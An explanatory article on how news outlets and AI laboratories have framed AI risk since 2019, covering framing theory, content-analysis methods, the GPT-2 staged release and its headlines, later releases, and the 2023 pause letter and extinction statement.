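# How the press and AI laboratories have framed AI risk since 2019

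## What does it mean to frame AI risk, and how is coverage studied?

News coverage of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with two kinds of danger. Immediate harms are those AI already causes or could cause soon, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Since 2019, much of the coverage has started with the laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A laboratory announces that it is holding back a model, or publishes a test score or a safety report, and journalists report on it. In February 2019, for example, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-2, a text-generating model.

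People who study this coverage borrow the ideas of framing and agenda-setting from older research on political news. Framing is the way a text presents an issue, and agenda-setting is the effect of coverage on how important the issue seems.

### Framing

Studies of AI coverage commonly start from a definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing* (1993), he wrote that a writer frames an issue by selecting some parts of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge those responsible and what to do about it. A single text need not do all four. His example is American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and presented American support for the other side as the remedy.

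What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians argued over whether to attack Iraq at once or to try sanctions first and probably attack later. Almost nobody prominent proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news and it gained few supporters.

A laboratory might announce that it has built a model that writes convincing text, and that it will not release the model for now because people might misuse it. Three reporters could write different stories about this announcement, all of them accurate.

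| | Misuse story | Publicity story | Race story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Fraudsters and propagandists could flood the internet with fake text | The company's talk of danger misleads readers | Rivals will soon build the same thing |
| Cause | A powerful tool, and people willing to abuse it | The company wants attention, customers or investors | Competition between companies or countries |
| Judgement | The company acted responsibly | The company is exaggerating | Holding back alone achieves little |
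| Remedy | Withhold the model, or release it in steps | Publish it and let outsiders test it | Build faster, or agree with rivals to slow down |

All three reporters could use the same blog post, the same sample of the model's writing and the same sceptical professor, but they differ in what they put at the top and what they drop. The race story is harder to classify because its problem and cause fit two opposite remedies, so a researcher who records only "race" will not know which policy the reader came away with. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, tracked "AI Competition" as a separate frame, alongside "Killer Robots" and "World Without Work", in a collection of 7.9 million American news articles from 2012 to 2020.

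Entman's best-known evidence that frames matter comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that 200 people would be saved under the safe option, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

That experiment changes the wording but keeps the facts fixed, whereas the three stories above differ in their facts, as most news stories do. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, object that researchers often speak of framing when one text covers financial risks and another covers social consequences, which is a difference in content. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar similarly complain that the word now covers so many media effects that it explains very little. These criticisms seem broadly right.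 When a researcher reports that newspapers "framed AI as a threat", this usually means that the newspapers wrote about threats more than about other things, and the Kahneman and Tversky result gives little guidance on how much that influences readers.

### Agenda-setting

The founding study of agenda-setting is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote in the 1968 presidential election, and asked them to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were talking about. They also measured how much weight each main issue received in political news from the nine newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that served the town. The correlation between this weight and the weight voters gave each issue was 0.967, where 1 is a perfect match.

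McCombs and Shaw said this correlation did not prove that the press had set the voters' agenda. The study compared one group of voters with one group of outlets at one time. They argued against the possibility that the voters had influenced the news, since five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. But the correlation can't rule out that editors and voters were both reacting to the war in Vietnam. A decade later, researchers still disagreed about which way the influence ran, according to *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News*.

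Scheufele and Tewksbury put the difference between the two ideas as "whether we think about an issue and how we think about it". On their account agenda-setting works through memory: an issue that people keep meeting in the news comes to mind easily, and so seems important. Framing works by connecting things, as when a story about taxes invites readers to judge them by their effect on unemployment. Mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, they suggest, while framing probably needs a reader who is paying attention. (McCombs later argued that framing is only a finer-grained kind of agenda-setting. Many researchers reject this.)

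If they are right, the publicity story in the table has the side effect of reminding readers of the danger it encourages them to discount. Someone who only skims the headline may remember the topic but not the advice to discount it.

### How a content analysis works

In content analysis, people or software systematically code many texts to measure what they contain. Researchers' choices during this process affect the results a good deal.

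Researchers begin by choosing outlets. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied five widely read American dailies from January 2009 to September 2018 and found 2,485 articles, 1,475 of them from the *New York Times*. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, wanted the news that most people see, so they started from the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the *New York Times*. If two such studies disagree, the reason could easily be that they sampled different outlets, such as the *Times* in one and the *Daily Mail* in the other.

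Researchers then filter the results, which removes most of them. Ryazanov and colleagues retrieved 15,539 articles by keyword. They removed 132 that were not in English, 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, and 4,525 that never mentioned AI in the body of the text, and ended with 5,846. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, began with 921,057 web addresses from six countries. They kept only those from a list of recognised news outlets, partly to exclude sites that distribute press releases, and this left 178,172. They could retrieve the text of only 31,252, because the rest were no longer online or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages.

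Two of these routine steps affect what a study can show about the laboratories' influence. Excluding press-release sites removes a company's own press releases but keeps articles that lightly rewrite them. Removing duplicates is sensible for studying language, but it hides how widely a single story was published.

Then people code the articles with a codebook, a fixed list of questions to answer about each text. Chuan and colleagues sampled 399 articles, in proportion to the number from each newspaper and year. Their coders judged each article as a whole, recording its main topic, the kinds of risk and benefit in it, how specifically the writer discussed them, the overall tone and the sources quoted. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) instead split thirty years of the *New York Times* into paragraphs and paid online workers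 to rate more than 8,000 of them, with three workers rating each paragraph.

Coders disagree, so researchers check how often they reach the same answer. Chuan and colleagues had three trained graduate students code the same 40 articles and reported an average agreement of 0.8, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Fast and Horvitz show how the level of agreement required can affect the results. For worries about military uses of AI, they compared the workers' votes with their own reading. When one vote out of three was enough, 81% of the flagged paragraphs expressed the worry. Requiring two votes raised that to 100% but missed about four in ten of the genuine cases. They chose the one-vote rule for all the hopes and fears they tracked, which catches more genuine cases but also lets in more mistakes.

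Language models now do much of the coding. Allaham and colleagues labelled 300 articles by hand according to whether each reported some effect of AI on people or society. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a written definition of such an effect and compared its answers with theirs. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is again perfect. Because 77% of the hand-labelled articles reported an effect, a program that always answered "yes" would be right 77% of the time, but it would score only about 0.43 on this measure. The researchers then ran GPT-4o on the whole collection.

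That question was fairly easy, though. Telling a misuse story from a publicity story is harder, and a good score on the first task does not imply a good score on the second. It also matters whose judgement the model has to match. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied the method to 27 countries, and a single member of the team supplied the hand labels. *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a study of news about psychedelic drugs, had a stronger check. Its model's tone scores closely followed the average of 29 human raters and were more consistent than the humans' own scores.

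Entman's more basic concern about all such counting was that coders often give positive and negative statements equal weight, even though readers are much more likely to notice a headline than a caveat in the twentieth paragraph.

Even a careful count of articles doesn't show how they affected readers. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text doesn't guarantee that it influenced readers, who bring their own ideas. Chuan and colleagues say they assume no causal link between coverage and opinion. Ryazanov and colleagues don't even claim that the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, caused the changes they measured in press language. To show an effect on readers, a researcher needs something like a survey experiment, which gives different texts to randomly chosen groups and compares their answers. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware thesis, is an early example about AI,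 and it pairs the experiment with a content analysis.

### From a laboratory's post to a headline

Content analysis usually starts from the published article, but a fair amount has happened by then. The order isn't fixed, but a large announcement often goes roughly as follows.

A few days before an announcement, the company's press office offers a few reporters an interview, a demonstration or the technical paper. In return, they accept an embargo, a promise not to publish before an agreed time. This gives the reporters time to read the material and call outside experts, and gets the company several stories at once from reporters it chose. At the agreed time, the company publishes a blog post, now often with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. The briefed reporters publish almost immediately. A wire service such as Reuters or the Associated Press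 sends a short version to the many outlets that subscribe to it. The rest rewrite the blog post, the wire copy or a competitor's story, often under a headline the reporter did not write.

The last stages multiply whatever came before. McCombs and Shaw already suspected in 1972 that the wire services did much to make different outlets agree on what counted as major news. Ryazanov and colleagues describe it as general practice for sites to republish an article with small changes, such as a new headline. (Their 4,827 duplicates overstate this, because overlapping keyword searches also produced some.)

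Scheufele and Tewksbury use the term "frame building" for the efforts of interest groups, politicians and journalists to shape how the news presents an issue. A laboratory has an advantage because its post about a withheld model already contains a problem (misuse), a cause (bad actors) and a remedy (withholding), while a reporter on a deadline has to look for any other version. Entman argued that journalists who follow ordinary rules of balance still often let the most skilful media managers impose a frame, because adding a few contrary facts is different from challenging the frame. For example, quoting one doubtful professor near the end of a story about misuse does not change the story's frame.

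### The tone of coverage before 2019

Most researchers who studied the years before GPT-2 found that coverage was favourable to AI and largely about business. Fast and Horvitz counted two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles in the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2016. *From Skynet to Siri* also reports mostly positive coverage in three newspapers and a cable news network, although one of the two most common frames in that coverage was "Pandora's box", in which science runs out of control.

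Some people believed that journalists were hostile to AI and kept using images from the *Terminator* films. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested this belief in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* and found no support for a negative bias. A weakness of the study is that it relies on software tone scores that are hard to interpret, which Ryazanov and colleagues call "black-box". Still, the result fits with what human coders found in other studies.

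Coverage favoured AI by a smaller margin in Chuan and colleagues' sample, where 52.9% of articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 47.6% at least one risk. Business was the most common main topic, at 35% of articles, and it made the overall tone more positive because 51 business articles discussed only benefits and 15 only risks. People from companies were also the most common sources, appearing in 64.7% of articles, compared with 29.1% for scientists. A 2018 Reuters Institute study also found that industry was prominent in British coverage.

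*AI in the headlines* (Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, 2020) covered only articles about the ethics of AI. It classed 173 of the 254 articles as balanced or neutral, 55 as critical and 26 as enthusiastic. The most common issues were privacy and prejudice in algorithms. These results differ from those of the other studies but don't contradict them, because a search for "ethics" will naturally find more criticism than a search for "artificial intelligence". They show that critical coverage existed and was mainly about immediate harms.

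Concern about AI was growing from a low base. Ryazanov and colleagues reviewed the earlier research and describe press coverage as generally positive, with a slight negative trend. Fast and Horvitz found that the share of AI articles that raised loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s, though this finding rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and a mention counted if just one worker labelling the text marked it. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, ethics appeared in 8.1% of articles in 2017 and 26.8% in 2018. Writers were fairly specific about job losses, privacy and misuse, but much vaguer about threats to human existence. Chuan and colleagues stopped collecting articles on 16 September 2018, five months before OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

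## What happened when OpenAI withheld GPT-2?

OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It normally published its models for anyone to download, but this time it published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, and withheld the full version.

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. It writes text by repeatedly picking one of the likelier words and adding it to the end. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. It set records on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets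 of tasks used to compare models, but people still did better wherever OpenAI had a human score.

Most people cared less about the records than about the writing. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue program's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence. He was "pretty shocked" when he read GPT-2's news story about English-speaking unicorns. But OpenAI estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had chosen the published samples by hand.

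### What OpenAI wrote, and what reporters got first

OpenAI's post listed four ways people might misuse such a model: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. All four are immediate harms, and the post does not mention human extinction. The post also listed useful applications, such as writing assistants and better translation.

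OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would at first limit how many could do so and give people in AI more time to discuss what such systems might do. It promised to discuss the policy publicly again in six months.

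The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had emailed selected reporters under embargo, with the same explanation that it later put in the post. At least one outlet, MIT Technology Review, also tried the full model. Its article *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opens with a fake report, written by GPT-2, that Russia had declared war on the United States. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had.

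Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave MIT Technology Review a forecast that was not in the post. He said people could use the technology for propaganda if it matured, which he expected to take "one or two years". OpenAI was "trying to get ahead of this". The magazine also quoted a sceptic, Richard Socher, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, who pointed out that people can easily write fake news without AI. His doubt came in the last paragraph, and Entman's work on framing would suggest that, placed there, it did little to shift the story's focus from misuse.

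### Who first wrote "too dangerous to release"?

The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's post or in the parts of the email that The Next Web quoted. It came from headlines on the first day, 14 February. The *Guardian*'s was "New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and *Wired*'s was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Both outlets published as the embargo ended, so it isn't clear which was first. Slashdot reused the *Guardian*'s headline for a discussion page, *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release* (2019), where readers were already commenting at 5.29 that afternoon. An OpenAI employee might have used the words in an interview.

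The *Guardian*'s version seems a fair summary, since a laboratory that withholds a model because people might misuse it does think the model may be too dangerous to release. The problem arose when other writers shortened the phrase. The next day, the *Independent* published Cockburn's (2019) *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, which dropped the "may be". TechRadar presented this as a settled judgement in its headline, *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. By November, the computer security company Sophos (2019) was telling readers of its news site that GPT-2's creators had "initially deemed" it too dangerous to release.

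OpenAI objected to this reading at the time. According to The Next Web, the company said it did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but wasn't sure it was safe, and that it was worried about text generators in general. The correction had little effect on how people remember the case. In 2026, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos revived comparisons with GPT-2. That April, a Hacker News user posted an old *Slate* article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)* (surprisetalk, 2026). One of the first replies listed "GPT-2 too dangerous" among "classic OpenAI moments".

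Not every outlet used the phrase. In *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing AI*, Lee (2019) of the BBC put "malicious" in quotation marks and pointed out that admitting the system could produce fake news also meant admitting its output was unreliable. In The Verge, *OpenAI’s New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (Vincent, 2019) described the system's uses and dangers.

Much of the coverage linked GPT-2 to stories readers already knew. *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (Kahn, 2019) began with Russian interference in the 2016 American election. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, later noted that in the months before the announcement people had been hearing a lot about deepfakes, which are AI-made images and videos of things that never happened. Several reporters introduced OpenAI as a company backed by Elon Musk, who was well known for warning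 about AI but was no longer involved. A *Guardian* columnist told readers to brace for the "robot apocalypse", although OpenAI had written about spam and false news.

The Next Web put much of the blame on OpenAI's email, which was half about one model and half about the ethics of publishing such models at all. This is persuasive, because a reporter with a deadline and a single headline will naturally combine the two into a story about a dangerous model. But the site's later coverage shows that careful wording from OpenAI might not have been enough. The site had called GPT-2 "impressive, not terrifying", yet after OpenAI released an update, it ran an article whose writer had tried the model and was "legitimately terrified for the future of humanity".

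### How OpenAI released the model in steps

In February OpenAI had promised only to revisit its decision. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI adopted a plan it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions while watching for misuse, and share the unreleased versions with selected research partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report on the process, explained that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

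| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Evidence OpenAI offered |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | A list of possible misuses and hand-picked samples |
| May | 355 million | Its own judgement that the misuse risk was well below that of the full model, and that many others could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | A survey on whether people believed GPT-2's articles, tests of detection software, and talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
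| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A small gain in believability over the previous version, a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, and "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later revised them.)

The evidence improved over the nine months, but it didn't clearly support release. In August, OpenAI reported a study by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released a larger version of GPT-2 in the same post.

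By November, OpenAI had new credibility scores from Cornell. Readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI said the small gain over the 774-million version made it more inclined to release the full model. People had found GPT-2's text convincing in both studies, but OpenAI compared it with a newspaper in August and with an already public version in November. The November comparison tends to favor continuing a staged release, since each version is only slightly better than the one before.

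OpenAI's detector fell short of the company's own standard. In August, OpenAI estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November, its detector was about 95% accurate, which OpenAI said was not enough for a detector used alone. For example, suppose a program catches 95% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. In a batch of 1,000 articles that includes 10 written by machine, it would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 written by people.

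Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that misuse was possible. Its researchers gave GPT-2 extra training on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each cause. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat.

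### The two graduates

By August other people could make their own GPT-2. In the post of 20 August, OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University, released one. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google. They argued that since others could do the same, publishing the model would help people build defences. *Wired*, which in February had called GPT-2 too dangerous to make public, covered them under the headline "OpenAI Said Its Code Was Risky. Two Grads Re-Created It Anyway".

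Others who could have published held back. Earlier that summer, a student had trained a model of the same size and announced that he would release it, but he changed his mind after talking to people who disagreed. His copy also turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a similar system that writes news, and at first kept its large versions private. The start-ups Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also limited what they released.

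This is the best evidence that OpenAI's example influenced anyone. It also suggests that such a norm is fragile, because two graduates can end the waiting. By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, others had already published larger ones. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule so that people would have one complete staged release to learn from.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many researchers criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using danger as clickbait. VentureBeat reported that she also argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious people from replicating it. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that perhaps people should stop having babies, since every new human could also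 spread fake news.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made the case more carefully in a blog post a few days after the announcement. He found it plausible that OpenAI's staff were worried, and he agreed that fake text was a risk. But he argued that OpenAI habitually used its blog to win attention for immature work, often by playing up safety. The *New York Times*, for example, had covered OpenAI's unsurprising finding that a program trained towards the wrong goal learns the wrong behaviour. The big stories about GPT-2 had all coincided with OpenAI's post, and Lipton thought the company had probably planned this.

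Lipton also asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding the model. He argued that its paper described mainstream work that dozens of laboratories might produce in a month or two, so withholding the model made sense only if OpenAI was somehow special. A reader replied that OpenAI had admitted all this and only wanted to gain a little time. Lipton answered that OpenAI had gained nothing, and that a publicity stunt was a bad way to start a serious discussion.

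Lipton was too pessimistic about timing, since six months passed before anyone published a full-sized copy. His evidence about motives is also weaker than it looks, because any embargo makes stories appear together, even one for an ordinary product. Reporters' early access is more suggestive. A laboratory that mainly wanted to know whether its model was dangerous would have shown it to outside researchers before reporters, and OpenAI seems to have shown it to reporters first. Less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI also set up a company that could take investors' money. None of this shows what anyone at OpenAI intended, and a sincere warning can also be useful publicity.

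The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, but she was impressed by the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, thought his colleagues were wrong to dismiss the story. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote that it didn't matter much that the method was old. Everyone he had shown it to outside the field was amazed, and he had been warning about such models for some time, with little effect until OpenAI showed what one could do.

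Howard then estimated that withholding the model would delay everyone else by at least a couple of months, which he welcomed. OpenAI's earlier model had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. A model ten times the size would need about 80 for a month, which would cost around $50,000 to rent, or perhaps $100,000 with some trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could train it on about $20,000 of equipment. He compared the delay to the practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw are expected to warn people before publishing the details.

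But a government that wanted to influence an election could easily spend $100,000, while the small groups that might help to defend against it could not. Howard concluded that releasing the model would bring misuse sooner and that withholding it would leave fewer defences. Asked whether OpenAI should release it, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." The graduates' copy cost about as much as he had predicted.

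### Testing a norm before anyone needed it

OpenAI's main reply to its critics was that researchers would one day build something they should not publish, and that they ought to work out how to handle this beforehand, whether or not GPT-2 itself was dangerous. It had already written in its charter, a 2018 statement of principles, that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. VentureBeat reported that two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told a panel they had been cautious because they weren't confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

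This seems to me the right place to look for a defence, but readers can judge for themselves from how the debate went.

A rehearsal is useful even if the danger turns out to be small, but the argument's weakness is that the public has to know it is a rehearsal. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in the second paragraph of its post, but someone who saw only a headline about a dangerous AI would have taken it for a real warning.

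The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI* asked the company to publish the model and said that its refusal to do so was the only surprising part of the announcement. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* challenged a popular comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier without causing disaster. The essay argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

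The EFF, an American digital rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. It welcomed the debate but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. That criticism is hard to answer for February, when most of the headlines appeared, because OpenAI had not yet published any measurements of misuse. It is easier to answer for August, when OpenAI had partners and survey results.

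### What the quiet release proves

No obvious wave of machine-written propaganda followed the release in November. This counts against the boldest headlines, because if GPT-2 had been too dangerous to release, years as a free download should have produced some visible harm. A full release in February would probably have been uneventful too, since the model often wrote nonsense and people can easily write fake news themselves.

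But the November release was a poor test of the danger, because the graduates' copy had already been public for more than two months. Quiet misuse would also have been hard to spot, for the same reason that OpenAI's detector was not good enough. Clark's forecast, moreover, was about what the technology might become. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had caught five covert influence campaigns using its models, though it saw little sign that the models had helped them gain much of an audience. On that evidence, OpenAI correctly predicted in 2019 what people would try to do with the technology but overestimated how well it would work.

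The quiet release doesn't show what OpenAI's motives were either, because a model would turn out to be harmless whether a laboratory had honestly overestimated the danger or exaggerated it for attention.

### GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI continued to restrict access with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that it offered in June 2020 only as an online service with a waiting list. Customers could send text to the model and get text back, but could not download it. OpenAI said it chose this approach because selling access would pay for research, few others could afford to run so large a model, and it could cut off anyone who misused it. Because the restriction now also served OpenAI's business, the motive is harder to judge than in 2019. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021.

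The best-known stories about GPT-3 were about its writing. In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an essay by the model, headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper's editors had assembled it from eight outputs. Critics also complained again that reporters got access before researchers. In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly put off their requests for access while giving it widely to the media. They had to ask a colleague to run their tests.

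*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper from Stanford, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access to a model, partly because outside testers might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Reporters who depend on a laboratory's briefings have a similar reason to be careful about criticizing it.

In April 2022, OpenAI again began with a small group of users and a waiting list when it released DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions. It had removed violent and sexual images from the training data, and it published a document about the risks. Much of the coverage was cheerful, and *Cosmopolitan* used the model to make a magazine cover that June. The critical stories were mainly about immediate harms. In May, for example, *Wired* reported on racial and gender stereotypes in the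 model's images. These are only a few prominent examples, but none focused on the decision to limit access, which had been the main news with GPT-2.

A competitor soon showed that one company's limits could achieve little. Stability AI planned to offer its image model, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service began, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI published them officially in August 2022, and OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone the following month.

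## How did ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings change the coverage?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free chatbot on 30 November 2022, without the waiting lists it had used for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. In the launch post, it cautioned mainly that some answers would sound right but be wrong. Early stories were about what people did with ChatGPT, such as writing school essays, and about the threat it posed to Google's search business. The best-known warnings came between March and May 2023, from campaigners, academics and laboratory heads.

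| Date in 2023 | Event | Campaigners | Academics | Laboratory heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Open letter asking for a pause | Future of Life Institute | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, but nobody running OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic |
| 1 May | News that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google | None | Hinton, who had also worked for Google for a decade | None |
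| 16 May | Senate hearing on AI | None | Gary Marcus | Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety | Hinton, Bengio | Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic |

### The pause letter

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter, along with exam scores that also made news.

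The letter covered immediate harms as well as existential risk. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. It blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. The campaigners based their warning partly on research and partly on what the laboratories themselves had already said about the danger.

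The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Fortune (2023) instead opened its report with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month, but this became public only in April.

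Fortune also described the request as a moratorium on developing "advanced A.I. systems", which is broader than what the letter asked for. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

### Hinton and Altman

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the technique behind systems like ChatGPT. On 1 May the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google. In the headline, it called him "the Godfather of A.I." and said he was warning of danger ahead. He worried about fake images and text, jobs, and machines becoming more intelligent than people. The same day he objected on Twitter to any suggestion that he had left to criticise Google, which he thought had acted responsibly.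 He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company.

The reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a study that covered four British and American outlets over 11 years, according to Ryazanov and colleagues' review of earlier research. A few specialist reporters decide much of what the best-known newspapers publish about AI, and an expert with something to announce will naturally call one of them.

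Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and he suggested that a government agency should license the most powerful models. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, quote the *Telegraph*'s headline, "AI threatens ‘significant harm’, admits chatbot boss". They point out that it omits who or what would be harmed. The word "admits" also suggests that Altman conceded the point under questioning, although he had come to ask for regulation.

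### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group that does research and campaigns on AI risk, released its one-sentence statement on 30 May. The signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preamble, the group said that experts found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that it wanted to "open up discussion".

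Many signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk are academics, and the center put them first. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) begins "Top AI Scientists Warn", and the text names Hinton and Bengio before Altman and Hassabis. Several outlets reversed this order. The German broadcaster DW ran the headline *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). IT Brew (2023), a trade newsletter, put chief executives in its headline and described the list as a who's who of the people building the technology. These are only a few outlets, but the preference makes sense, because a warning about a technology is more surprising from a manufacturer than from a scientist.

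Some of the strongest wording came from the group's press release, whose headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reported that the signatories were "equating the risks". The sentence they signed compares the priority the risks deserve, not their size or likelihood.

The extinction statement leaves out half of what Entman looked for in a frame. It has a problem and a very general remedy, but no cause and nobody to blame. The pause letter named a cause, the race between laboratories, and a specific remedy that would have required a sacrifice from them. This difference is probably why the heads of three leading laboratories could sign the extinction statement after not signing the pause letter. Some people in the industry signed neither. Meta's LeCun did not sign the extinction statement, and CIO Dive found no signatories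 from Amazon or Hugging Face.

Sceptical coverage appeared on the day of the statement, when the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Six months before ChatGPT and six months after

Ryazanov and colleagues measured the change in coverage in the most detail. They studied 5,846 articles published between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023 on 18 popular free news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. ChatGPT launched in the middle of this period.

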